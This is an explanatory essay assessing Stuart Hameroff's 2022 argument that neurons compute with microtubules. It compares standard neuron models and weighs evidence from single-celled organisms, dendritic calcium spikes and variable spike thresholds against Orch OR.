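# Stuart Hameroff's case for a neuroscience based on the cytoskeleton instead of the neuron as a bit

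## The 2022 paper and the model of the neuron it attacks

Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, has argued since the early 1980s that brain cells process information internally, in the protein filaments that give them their shape. Most accounts of the brain instead hold that perception, thought and consciousness arise from the electrical pulses that nerve cells, or neurons, send one another in a very large network. In *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, Hameroff (2022) calls on neuroscience to abandon this model. In his view, it treats each neuron as a simple switch in a computer, and so it can explain neither consciousness nor much of what living cells do.

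Hameroff's paper appeared on 16 June 2022 in *Frontiers in Molecular Neuroscience* as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article, so it interprets other people's experiments and reports no new ones. The editor was Andrew Adamatzky of the University of the West of England, whose work on problem-solving in slime mould is cited on the second page. It is normal for an editor to know the field, and two outside reviewers also read the paper, but Adamatzky had built part of his own research on one of its premises.

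The paper combines three claims: that neurons are far more complex than the usual models of them, that microtubules, the filaments Hameroff cares most about, compute, and that consciousness is not computation at all. A reader can accept the first and reject the other two.

### Neurons, spikes and microtubules

*Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, introduces the neuron with the comparison that Hameroff dislikes. The branching dendrites are the "input device", the cell body (or soma) is the "central processing unit", and the axon, a long fiber, is the "output device" that carries signals to other cells. At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, in the vertebrate brain, an arriving pulse releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and opens channels in the next cell's membrane. Ions flow in and shift the voltage across that membrane by about one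 millivolt.

At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 65 millivolts below the outside. If enough small voltage shifts arrive close together to raise it by 20 to 30 millivolts, the neuron produces a spike (or action potential), a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon without changing shape. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that triggering a spike takes roughly 20 to 50 incoming spikes. Since all the spikes of one neuron look alike, information is carried by their number and timing rather than their shape.

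All of this happens at the cell's surface. The interior holds the cytoskeleton, a network of protein filaments that gives the cell its shape and moves things around within it. Microtubules are the hollow filaments in this network. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) describes them as cylinders 25 nanometers wide and anywhere from a few hundred nanometers to, apparently, meters long. They are built from tubulin, a peanut-shaped protein. Tubulins stack in columns, usually thirteen to a microtubule, and the columns join side by side into a lattice in which each tubulin has six neighbors. Motor proteins carry cargo along microtubules to the synapses, and in a dividing cell microtubules pull the chromosomes apart. Beyond these undisputed functions, Hameroff treats each tubulin as a unit of information whose state depends on the states of its neighbors.

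### What "simple neuron" can mean

Hameroff describes his target as the Hodgkin-Huxley "integrate-and-fire" threshold logic device. This phrase combines quite different models, and his criticism is stronger against some of them than others.

The crudest model treats the neuron as a bit. Hameroff complains in *Research Overview*, a page on his university website, that scientists often equate spikes with the bits of a digital computer. Taken literally, this means a neuron is either on or off at each tick of a clock. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed units of this sort, with no voltage or ions, in the 1940s and showed that networks of them can carry out logic.

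The integrate-and-fire neuron is older and richer. Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, traces it to Louis Lapicque in 1907, nearly half a century before Hodgkin and Huxley. It treats the membrane as a leaky container for electric charge. In the form that EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, an online textbook chapter from the technical university in Lausanne, sets out, the voltage u obeys

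τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

where u_rest is the resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane and τ the time constant, which measures how fast charge leaks away (about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron). A separate rule handles the spike: when u reaches a fixed threshold, the model records a spike and sets u back to a lower value.

Suppose the neuron rests at −65 millivolts, has its threshold at −45 and returns to rest after each spike. A steady current that would eventually raise the voltage by 30 millivolts if the neuron didn't fire (R·I = 30) brings it to about −53 after 5 milliseconds and to the threshold after 11, so the neuron fires about 91 times a second. At R·I = 40 it fires about 144 times a second, and at R·I = 18 it never fires, because the voltage levels off at −47. Each spike is all or nothing, but even this model neuron is more than a bit,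 because its firing rate varies smoothly with the input above the threshold and its spikes can occur at any moment.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did something different in 1952. They measured the currents through the membrane of a squid's giant axon and wrote equations from which the spike itself follows. As EPFL's *Hodgkin-Huxley Model* gives them, the main one is

C du/dt = −g_Na m³h (u − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (u − E_K) − g_L (u − E_L) + I(t)

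C is the capacitance of the membrane. The three terms after the equals sign are the currents carried by sodium, potassium, and the other ions that leak through the membrane. Each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current changes direction. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation and moves toward a value that depends on the voltage. In a spike, a rise in voltage quickly increases m, sodium rushes in, and the voltage climbs further. More slowly, a fall in h closes the sodium channels while a rise in n lets potassium out, and the voltage falls back.

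The Hodgkin-Huxley equations contain no strict threshold. In EPFL's example, a one-millisecond current pulse of 6.9 microamperes per square centimeter raises the voltage by less than 10 millivolts before it falls again, while a pulse of 7.0 produces a full spike. Carefully chosen currents between those two values produce responses of every size in between. The response also depends on the history of the input. A neuron held down by an inhibitory current can fire when that current stops, with no input at all. Wulfram Gerstner writes in his lecture slides that the model has no current threshold and no voltage threshold, only an "effective" one that depends on the typical input. EPFL also notes that, for practical purposes, the model can often be treated as if it had a threshold. But the lack of a strict one matters here because Hameroff counts a firing threshold that varies from spike to spike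 as a departure from Hodgkin-Huxley behavior.

Hodgkin and Huxley did not offer a theory of what neurons compute, either. They did not know how ions cross the membrane, and *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* quotes them calling their equations "an empirical description" of changes in permeability. Later modelers have added to the equations freely. Biologists now know of about 200 kinds of ion channel, and according to EPFL, the framework accommodates extra channels well.

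The unit of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, is something else again. It multiplies each input x by an adjustable weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

If f is a step function, the output is 0 or 1 and the unit descends from McCulloch and Pitts's. Most units in use now have a graded f. A common choice leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so sums of 0.3 and 7 give outputs of 0.3 and 7. Such a unit produces no spikes and is not binary. Hameroff nonetheless describes artificial neural networks as made of threshold logic devices.

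The charge of excessive simplicity is fair against the bit, partly fair against the integrate-and-fire unit, and unfair against Hodgkin and Huxley, who left out the cell's interior because they were explaining the spike. Modelers who use the simple versions acknowledge the simplification. Gerstner and colleagues call summing up to a threshold "a first and rough approximation", and Naud and Gerstner, in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, argue that one need not model every ion flow and protein interaction to study computation. This approach assumes that the omitted detail makes little difference at the level of the network. Hameroff needs evidence that this assumption is wrong, and that it is wrong because of microtubules in particular.

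### The steps of the argument

Hameroff begins with organisms that have no neurons or synapses. *Paramecium*, a swimming single cell, and the slime mould *Physarum* can still find food and solve problems. He says they do this with their cytoskeleton, using microtubules and cilia, the beating hairs that microtubules stiffen. Neurons contain the same structures in abundance, with some 10 million to a billion tubulins per cell. He concludes that neurons also process information internally, and that this processing influences when they fire.

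Finally, Hameroff wants neuroscience to see the brain as a "scale-invariant hierarchy", in which similar patterns of oscillation repeat at every level. The top level is networks of neurons, which oscillate a few times a second. The levels below are single neurons, then microtubules, then electrons inside tubulin, which oscillate trillions of times a second, and at the bottom the geometry of spacetime. In this picture, influence runs both up and down the hierarchy. Activity at synapses alters tubulins chemically, and vibrations in microtubules alter the firing of neurons.

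The inference is weakest where it moves from use to control. A *Paramecium* needs its cilia to swim around an obstacle, but this does not show that the cilia work out the route, any more than a car's wheels do. Hameroff himself notes that all animal cells have a cytoskeleton, so having microtubules cannot be what makes a neuron special. He therefore emphasizes their arrangement. Microtubules are long and all point the same way in an axon, but in the dendrites and cell body they are short and point in opposite directions. He says this mixed arrangement occurs nowhere else in biology. Layer V pyramidal neurons, the large output cells of the cerebral cortex, have the largest collections of microtubules arranged this way, which is one reason he thinks consciousness most likely arises there. He grants that the purpose of the arrangement is unknown.

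Hameroff also lists things that he thinks the brain-as-computer view cannot explain. The brain processes an object's shape, color and motion in different places and at different times, yet a person sees one object. Memories can last a lifetime, while the proteins at synapses last only hours or days, so he proposes that memories are stored in microtubules instead. Brain activity that goes with conscious perception appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus, but people often respond within about 100 milliseconds. The usual conclusion is that they respond unconsciously first and that the feeling of control is an illusion. Hameroff proposes that quantum effects send information backward in time, which would allow conscious control. The timing problem hardly belongs on his list, since the usual conclusion does explain it, even if the explanation is unwelcome.

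The most serious charge is that this model of the neuron does not solve the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why any physical process comes with experience. But a more complicated neuron does not help answer that question. Hameroff and Penrose make a similar point about microtubules that process information by ordinary physics, writing that the approach "faced a reductionist dead-end" because it only adds more computation. Even if microtubules turned out to be excellent computers, the brain would still be a computer, so Hameroff needs a different kind of physics to explain a mind that is not one.

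### Orch OR

Orch OR, short for orchestrated objective reduction, is the theory that Hameroff and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose put forward in the mid-1990s. A quantum particle can be in a superposition of several states or places at once, but observers only find it in one. Physicists call this change collapse, or reduction, and disagree about what causes it. Penrose proposed that superpositions collapse by themselves, for gravitational reasons, after an average time t = ħ/E_G, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the superposed arrangements of mass. For an object in two places at once, E_G is the energy needed to pull one copy away from the other against gravity. More displaced mass means a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron's superposition might last thousands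 of years or more, and a 10-kilogram cat's far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. They suppose that each collapse comes with a brief proto-experience. In their theory, these experiences are random and disconnected in most matter, but microtubules "orchestrate" many tubulins into one superposition, whose collapse is a moment of full consciousness. Hameroff estimates that ten million such moments a second would require about 10¹⁶ of the brain's 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ tubulins.

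The formula gives the waiting time before a collapse but not which of the superposed states results. Hameroff and Penrose treat the moment of each collapse as random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. The idea that the outcome is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could produce it, comes separately from Penrose's reading of Gödel's theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that those statements are true, so their understanding cannot come from running such a system. Critics reply that mathematicians would first have to know that the system describing their own reasoning is consistent, which they cannot know. Even if the argument were sound, it would give no reason to look for the source of this understanding in microtubules.

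Heat is the long-standing physical objection. Random jostling from the surroundings destroys superpositions, which is why most quantum computers run near absolute zero, and a living cell is warm and about 70 percent water. Hameroff answers that proteins have oily interiors that keep water out, and that tubulin's interior contains 86 ring-shaped chemical groups whose electrons could oscillate together. He draws support from anesthesiology, his own field. Anesthetic gases as different as ether, nitrous oxide and xenon all abolish consciousness while sparing much other brain activity, and around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton found that the more soluble a gas is in oil, the more potent it is. That correlation suggests that the gases act at an oily site, but the site need not be in tubulin, since cell membranes and many other proteins also have oily regions. To connect anesthesia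 to tubulin, Hameroff and Penrose rely on an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues anesthetized tadpoles with a fluorescent compound and found that it bound to microtubules in the brain.

### Where the idea came from

Hameroff's account of his own path helps show why the claims can be separated. In *Orch OR*, another page on the university site, he recalls working in a cancer laboratory as a medical student in the early 1970s and watching microtubules separate the chromosomes of dividing cells. They seemed so purposeful that he wondered whether they might be molecular computers. The neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington had already considered a role for the cytoskeleton in single-celled animals, writing in 1951, "of nerve there is no trace, but perhaps the cyto-skeleton might serve."

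In 1982 Hameroff and Richard Watt turned the idea into a model in which tubulins switch between two states and a microtubule works as a grid of logical switches, with other proteins attached along its length to carry signals in and out. His 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* suggested that people might one day download consciousness into arrays of microtubules. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen, Hameroff and others simulated two microtubules joined by connecting proteins, and Hameroff reports that the pair showed a simple form of learning. Researchers outside the study of consciousness have also taken up this work. *On discovering functions in actin filament automata* credits Hameroff and Rasmussen with the idea and applies it to actin, another filament of the cytoskeleton.

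Hameroff's work up to this point was about computation. That changed when someone asked him how all this processing inside neurons would explain consciousness. He admitted he did not know, and the questioner sent him to Penrose's 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, which argued that consciousness is not computation and lacked only a place in the brain for it to happen. Hameroff proposed microtubules. He had already believed for more than a decade that they compute, and he had reached that belief without any quantum theory of mind.

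Hameroff had already made his case against the standard model of the neuron by the end of the 1990s. In a short commentary, *The neuron doctrine is an insult to neurons*, Hameroff (1999) objects to a view that he sums up as "brain = mind = computer" and says that neurons are far more complex than switches. He cites the cytoskeleton, direct electrical junctions between cells, processing between dendrites, apparent randomness and possible quantum computation. The 2022 paper repeats the word "insult". Its new material consists of measurements since 2013 of electrical resonances in isolated microtubules, and a 2021 study that detected fast oscillations inside living neurons in a dish.

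## Single-celled organisms that act without synapses

Hameroff is right that *Paramecium* and *Physarum* can do a good deal without synapses. Biologists know enough about both organisms to check how much of their behavior the cytoskeleton produces, and which parts.

### *Paramecium*

Brette (2021), in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, reviews more than a century of research on Paramecium, a pond organism 0.1 to 0.3 millimeters long. Its thousands of cilia beat 10 to 20 times a second and drive it forward in a spiral at about a millimeter a second. Weak acids attract it, perhaps as a sign of food. Paramecia also attract one another, because their respiration makes the water slightly acidic. When food runs out, two cells of opposite mating types attach by their mouth sides and exchange genetic material.

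*Paramecium* navigates mostly by one maneuver, the avoiding reaction. When it hits something solid, or swims into a repellent chemical or water of the wrong temperature, it backs up for a fraction of a second, turns, and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. If that way is bad too, it tries again. The same maneuver keeps it in good places. In a drop of weak acid, it swims straight until it reaches the edge, then backs up, so it stays inside. In a dead end too narrow to turn in, it bumps against the wall for about a minute, making some 40 avoiding reactions, before its backward runs suddenly lengthen to several millimeters, which may free it.

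The avoiding reaction begins when contact at the front end opens channels in the membrane. Calcium flows in and raises the voltage from its resting level of −30 to −20 millivolts. This rise opens voltage-sensitive calcium channels in the cilia, and the resulting rush of calcium is a spike. Unlike a typical neuron's spike, it is graded, so a harder knock produces a larger spike and a longer retreat. Once the calcium concentration inside the cilia passes about one micromolar, their power stroke turns forward and the cell backs up. The cell then removes the calcium, and the front cilia return to their normal stroke before the rear ones. The cell turns during this mismatch, though biologists do not yet know exactly how.

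Experimenters have tested these links one at a time. A cell stripped of its cilia still responds electrically to touch, so the touch sensors must sit in the main membrane. If researchers make the membrane leaky with detergent and add calcium, the cilia reverse their beat without any spike. If they release calcium inside one patch of cilia, that patch reverses.

In *Paramecium*, microtubules act at the last step, when the cilia bend. Each cilium contains nine pairs of microtubules in a ring around a central pair. Dynein, a motor protein, bends the cilium by making the pairs slide against each other, and calcium regulates the motors. *Paramecium* could not swim without its microtubules, but a change of voltage across the membrane determines when it backs up and turns. Hodgkin and Huxley described this kind of event, and Hameroff thinks neuroscience relies on it too much. The cilia don't need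 a controller to beat in orderly waves, because the water and the flexible body link each one to its neighbors.

Brette explains this competence in almost the opposite way to Hameroff. *Paramecium* is electrically much simpler than a pyramidal neuron because its voltage is nearly uniform throughout the cell. Brette attributes its abilities to the interaction between a spiking cell and its surroundings, and to the randomness of each turn. If he is right, what looks like problem-solving is trial and error, which takes very little internal processing.

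### *Physarum*

*Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, and its yellow, sheet-like body can cover up to several square meters, according to Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. It forages by spreading out and connecting the food it finds with a network of tubes.

In *Road Planning with Slime Mould* (2010), Adamatzky, who later edited Hameroff's paper, and Jeff Jones used oat flakes to mark the United Kingdom's ten most populous urban areas on a plate, then placed slime mould on London and let it grow. Its tubes joined the flakes in a network that matched the main motorways, except that it linked England to Scotland through Newcastle, in the east. The match is less surprising than it sounds because motorways mostly join neighboring cities, so any process that connects nearby points without using much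 extra tube will produce a similar network.

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth reported the best-known maze experiment in *Maze-Solving by an Amoeboid Organism* (2000). They let the slime mould fill every corridor of a small maze, then put food at two points. Over about eight hours it withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, usually leaving one thick tube along the shortest path. Because the slime mould already filled the maze, it did not have to explore as a rat would.

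Fluid flow can explain how it does so. The proteins actin and myosin, which also power muscles, contract the walls of the tubes and push fluid back and forth. Tubes with a strong flow widen and tubes with a weak flow shrink. In 2007 Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki put this into two equations:

Q = D·Δp/L and dD/dt = f(|Q|) − rD

Q is the flow through a tube, Δp the pressure difference between its ends, L its length, and D its conductivity, which is greater in wider tubes. The function f increases with flow, and r is the rate at which an unused tube decays. Suppose two equally wide tubes join the same two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. The longer tube carries half as much as the shorter one, or a third of the total flow. It therefore shrinks relative to the shorter one, carries even less, and can eventually vanish. The model finds short routes through a maze this way,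 and no part of it represents the whole maze.

The tubes can also hold a memory. For *Encoding Memory in Tube Diameter Hierarchy of Living Flow Network* (2021), Kramar and Alim fed the slime mould at one spot and watched its network change. Tubes leading toward the food widened while others shrank, and the new pattern affected where the organism later moved. They combined these observations with a model in which food releases a softening agent that the flow carries through the network.

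Hameroff is right that the cytoskeleton matters here, since actin is part of it. But actin's role is in contraction, as in muscle, and actin filaments are not microtubules. Mayne, Adamatzky and Jones go further in a 2015 paper on the slime mould's cytoskeleton. They imaged its filaments, proposed that the network carries and organizes signals, and simulated signals spreading through both actin and tubulin networks. The simulations produced ordered patterns. This makes the idea coherent, but the simulations cannot show that real filaments pass on signals, because they assume it.

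### Can a single cell learn?

Hameroff also says that these organisms learn. The simplest form of learning is habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. In associative learning, it comes to respond to one stimulus because another regularly follows, as Pavlov's dogs did to signals of food. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe a long-standing consensus that single cells can habituate but can't learn by association. They think this consensus should be reexamined, though they call the picture from most of the older studies "equivocal".

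In 1940 French drew single paramecia into a vertical capillary tube. They took about 30 seconds to escape from the bottom at first, and about 15 after a few trials. Several laboratories have reproduced the effect, which lasts at least two hours. But in *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped relative, the improvement appears only when the tube is vertical. Brette speculates that the cells start out trapped near the top because they tend to swim upward, and that long confinement suppresses this tendency. They would then escape faster without having learned a way out.

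In the early 1950s, Beatrice Gelber began testing whether *Paramecium* could learn to associate a wire with food. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds, coating it with bacteria on every third trial, and then tested the cells with a clean wire. More of them clung to it than before training, while cells that had met only clean wires showed no such change. Critics replied that bacteria had washed off into the water and altered the cells' behavior. Gershman and colleagues consider some of the criticism misplaced. Brette, however, points to a replication in which the effect appeared even when the whole experiment was run in the dark, where the cells had no obvious way to recognize the wire from a distance. That result makes a learned link between wire and food much less likely.

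The strongest *Paramecium* result is from 1979, when Todd Hennessey and colleagues paired a tone with an electric shock. After a few pairings, the cells gave the avoiding reaction when the tone began, before the shock arrived. They responded only to the tone they were trained on, either 300 or 500 hertz, and the response disappeared once the shock no longer followed the tone. The cells retained the response for at least 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?*, though nobody knows the mechanism.

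*Physarum* has done less well on this test. Chris Reid, a biologist who studies it, told The Transmitter in *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* that it has yet to show convincing associative learning. It does habituate to unpleasant chemicals, and *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes how one slime mould can pass this habituation to another by fusing with it.

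Recent work on *Stentor* has come closest to identifying the molecules involved. *Stentor* contracts into a ball when something jolts its dish, but if the jolts come once a minute it gradually stops responding, or habituates. *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports that habituated cells still contract when the jolt is stronger, so fatigue is an unlikely cause. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) gave the cells drugs that block protein synthesis. Such drugs impair memory in animals, but *Stentor* habituated faster and remembered longer. Extra calcium in the water also improved learning. Drugs that inhibit the enzymes that add phosphate groups to proteins or remove them made it worse. When a habituated cell divided, its daughters could stay habituated.

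CaMKII, one of the enzymes this work points to, is also central to Hameroff's theory of memory. He proposes that when calcium enters a neuron, CaMKII writes a memory into the microtubule by attaching phosphates to as many as six tubulins at once. In *Stentor*, a drug that inhibits CaMKII made habituation slower and weaker, but the drug also blocks calcium channels, so the effect may not come from inhibiting the enzyme. Rajan and colleagues think the phosphates alter touch receptors at the cell's surface. *No Brain Required* (2026), an account from UCSF, where they did the work, describes the storage of the memory as still unresolved. Hameroff's mechanism remains possible in *Stentor*, but the data do not favor it.

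There is now some evidence of associative learning in *Stentor* as well. In a 2026 preprint from Gershman's group, described in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells received a weak tap every 45 seconds, each followed a second later by a strong one. After about ten pairs they contracted at the weak tap, but this response faded as the pairs continued. An association would produce the initial increase, but strong taps might also do so by making a cell more excitable in general. The case for associative learning therefore depends on showing that the order and timing of the taps matter.

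PRBB's *Single cells are capable of learning* reports that Rosa Martínez Corral and colleagues modeled habituation in a single cell and found that a combination of fast and slow chemical reactions can produce it. The fast reactions handle the immediate response, and the slow ones keep a trace of earlier stimuli.

### Bacteria

A single cell can navigate and remember without microtubules. *E. coli*, for example, has no microtubules, only a distant relative of tubulin that helps it divide. It finds food by alternating straight runs with random tumbles, and it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising. To do this, it must in effect remember the concentration from a moment ago and compare it with the present one.

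*E. coli* also has longer-term memories. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech gave the same pulse of food to bacteria from stable conditions and to bacteria that had lived through alternating periods of plentiful and scarce food. The bacteria from changing conditions adapted far faster, according to The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026). Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* adds that such memories persist across generations.

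Microtubules are therefore unnecessary for basic navigation and memory. They could still process information in cells that have them, such as *Paramecium*, which does many things that *E. coli* cannot. But intelligent behavior in a cell without synapses is not by itself evidence that microtubules process information, since cells without microtubules also behave intelligently.

Some writers attribute more to single cells than Hameroff does but give microtubules a smaller role. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) argue that all cells, including bacteria, are conscious in some basic way. They regard the outer membrane of cells like ours as the primary "nanobrain" and microtubules as part of a secondary one that the membrane controls.

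### From one cell to a neuron

Hameroff can reasonably reply that knowing a voltage change triggers the avoiding reaction doesn't tell us everything that influences it, and that the mechanism of *Paramecium*'s best-documented learning is unknown. Sherrington's remark about the cytoskeleton addressed the same kind of gap, but he offered it only as a possibility and had no experiment to support it.

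Better support comes from *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that walks on 14 leg-like bundles of cilia. Larson, Garbus and colleagues analyzed its gait in *A Unicellular Walker Controlled by a Microtubule-Based Finite-State Machine* (2022). The legs moved through a limited set of configurations in preferred sequences, much like a finite-state machine, a simple kind of computer whose next step depends on its present state and input. Fibers made of microtubules connect the legs, and when the researchers disturbed the fibers, the coordination changed. So in at least one kind of cell, microtubules help to organize behavior in a way that can fairly be called computation. They appear to do it mechanically, by transmitting forces between the legs. Hameroff's theory instead requires individual tubulins to switch states and pass information along the lattice, which the *Euplotes* experiments did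 not test.

The argument from single cells to neurons is more persuasive without microtubules. *Stentor* and neurons share calcium signaling and CaMKII, and Wallace Marshall, the senior author of the *Stentor* study, thinks brain cells may have inherited their way of learning from cells that could learn alone. If one cell can hold a memory without synapses, a neuron may be able to as well. Gershman and colleagues take this possibility seriously, partly because of an estimate that computing with spikes takes about ten trillion times as much energy as computing with molecules inside the cell. The storage sites they suggest include RNA and chemical marks on DNA and its packaging proteins, none of which depends on tubulin.

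## Evidence from inside neurons

Hameroff relies on three sets of recordings from neurons and on an argument about where the brain stores memories. The recordings show that real neurons do things a simple threshold unit can't, but they are much weaker evidence that microtubules are responsible.

### Dendrites that compute

His best example of a complicated neuron is the human pyramidal neuron from the upper layers of the cortex, which Gidon and colleagues (2020) studied in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. With one electrode in the cell body and another in the main dendrite, they found that the dendrite produces its own calcium spikes. Unlike ordinary spikes, these vary in size. They are largest when the stimulus only just reaches the threshold and, unexpectedly, shrink as it gets stronger. Surgeons had removed the tissue from epilepsy patients,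 but according to *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*, slices from tumor patients behaved the same way, so epilepsy is unlikely to explain the spikes.

A response that rises and then falls as input increases allows one dendrite to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), the rule "one or the other but not both". A single threshold unit can't do this. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂, and fires when the weighted sum reaches θ. It must not fire without input, so θ is above zero. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Programmers solve this by adding a second layer of units. In the dendrite, one input triggers a large calcium spike, while two together overshoot the threshold and produce a small one. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated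 the XOR in a computer model based on their recordings, not in the tissue itself.

Hameroff cites this result, asks "How is that accomplished?" and turns to oscillations in microtubules for an explanation. But the researchers had already found a cause in the membrane. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the dendrites kept firing when the researchers kept sodium out, but stopped when they blocked calcium.

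Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested the idea in simulations of three human neurons. Moderate input made the simulated neuron fire, while input from two pathways at once held the dendrite at a high voltage and silenced the neuron. This worked whether the synapses were close together or far apart, but failed when they all fired at the same instant. The model calculates the calcium current with a formula fitted to behavior like that in Gidon's recordings, which gives a calcium spike that starts 10 millivolts above the threshold only about 43 percent of the full current. Because the formula already includes this weakening, the simulations show what such a current can do in a whole neuron, but not why it weakens.

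In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured complexity in another way, by training artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of a layer V pyramidal neuron. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated synapses, a network with one hidden layer was enough. This supports Hameroff's objection to equating a neuron with one unit of an artificial network. But the simulation included only membrane currents and synapses, with no computing microtubules, so a neuron can be this complex without them.

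### Spike thresholds that vary

Hameroff gives more weight to the fact that the voltage at which a cortical neuron fires varies from one spike to the next. He thinks consciousness may cause this variation. He proposes replacing the integrate-and-fire neuron with an "orchestrate-and-fire" one, in which quantum events in microtubules help determine when the cell fires.

Hameroff's evidence comes from Naundorf, Wolf and Volgushev's *Unique features of action potential initiation in cortical neurons* (2006). They recorded from 47 neurons in the visual cortex of cats, partly while showing the cats moving stripes, and from 22 neurons in slices of rat, mouse and cat brain. They counted a spike as starting when the voltage rose faster than 10 millivolts per millisecond. The voltage at which spikes started varied by up to 10 millivolts within a single recording in the cats, but by less than 2 in a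 Hodgkin-Huxley-type model. The real spikes also started about ten times more abruptly than the model's.

The cats were anesthetized, although Hameroff describes them as "awake, presumably conscious cats". Naundorf and colleagues report in their supplementary methods that they used ketamine and a sedative to put the cats under, then halothane and a mixture of 70 percent nitrous oxide and 30 percent oxygen to keep them under. According to Hameroff's theory, anesthetic gases like these abolish consciousness by disrupting oscillations in microtubules. He asks whether anesthesia would make neurons return to Hodgkin-Huxley behavior, and in these cats it did not. The experiment included no awake cats, so it can't show whether anesthesia reduces the variation, but it does show that large variation occurs without consciousness.

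He also writes that control neurons in culture showed no such variation. Naundorf and colleagues did not measure it in their slices, because they mostly drove those neurons with a constant current, so the voltage lacked its natural fluctuations. They cite an experiment by de Polavieja and others in which the starting voltages of cortical neurons in vitro varied as much as in a living brain when the neurons received fluctuating input. Naundorf and colleagues found the effect in every class of cortical cell they recorded, not only in the layer V neurons where Hameroff places consciousness.

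Their own explanation concerns sodium channels. In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations each channel opens independently of the others, and this creates a trade-off. If the channels respond more steeply to voltage, spikes start more abruptly, but their starting voltages vary less. The spread ΔV has an upper limit:

ΔV < k log G

Here k is the width of the voltage range over which the channels open, and G is the ratio between the largest and smallest sodium conductance available during the recording. To match the cats' neurons, G would have to be about 20,000, which is physically unrealistic. Naundorf and colleagues proposed that the channels cooperate, so that each channel that opens makes its neighbors more likely to open. If so, reducing the density of working channels should weaken the effect. When they blocked some of the channels in slices with tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, the spikes started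 more gradually, then recovered as the poison washed out.

David McCormick, Yousheng Shu and Yuguo Yu objected in 2007 that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations needed only a realistic cell shape to explain the recordings. Spikes begin in the axon, but the electrode records from the cell body. By the time current from the axon arrives there, the spike is already under way, so it seems to start suddenly and at varying voltages. They argued that a model with a separate axon reproduced both features without cooperating channels.

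Naundorf, Wolf and Volgushev (2007) objected in their published reply, *Hodgkin and Huxley model*, that this model assumes standard sodium currents, contrary to direct measurements. Volgushev, Mukovskiy and Wolf (2007) gave a longer answer in *The Elusive Action Potential*. The rival model makes the density of sodium current jump tenfold where the axon leaves the cell body, while measurements show almost no change over the first 30 micrometers and a mild increase after that. It also predicts that tetrodotoxin will make the spike's two stages more pronounced, whereas the spike actually becomes gradual. McCormick's group had also recorded from "blebs", swellings that form on cut axons. As a bleb forms, the cytoskeleton dissolves and rebuilds itself, including the spectrin mesh that holds sodium channels in place. The cytoskeleton matters to the dispute only here, as scaffolding.

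Later work has strengthened the case for geometry but has not settled the matter. Brette (2013), in *Sharpness of Spike Initiation in Neurons Explained by Compartmentalization*, showed that the cell body drains current from the axon, and that ordinary sodium channels open abruptly when the distance between the two exceeds a critical value. *The basis of sharp spike onset in standard biophysical models* reports that two connected compartments with standard channels are enough to produce a sharp start to the spike. On the other side, *Voltage sensors of a Na+ channel dissociate from the pore domain* describes pairing between sodium channels that might allow them to cooperate.

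The variable threshold also has ordinary candidate causes that don't involve microtubules. After a spike, some sodium channels stay shut for a while, so the next spike needs a higher voltage. Harrison, Wall and Richardson (2013), in *Slow sodium-channel inactivation underlies spike threshold variability*, cite measurements in which the threshold of layer V neurons jumped by up to 10 millivolts after a spike and took tens of milliseconds to return. Naundorf and colleagues left out spikes that followed another within 30 milliseconds, so this effect can't account for all the variation they found. But *Impact of Fast Sodium Channel Inactivation on Spike Threshold Dynamics* adds that the threshold also depends on the neuron's average voltage and on how quickly the voltage has been rising. Aldohbeyb, Vigh and Lear (2026), in *The impact of dynamic reversal potential*, still call the causes of variation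 between spikes unclear and look for them in changing ion concentrations.

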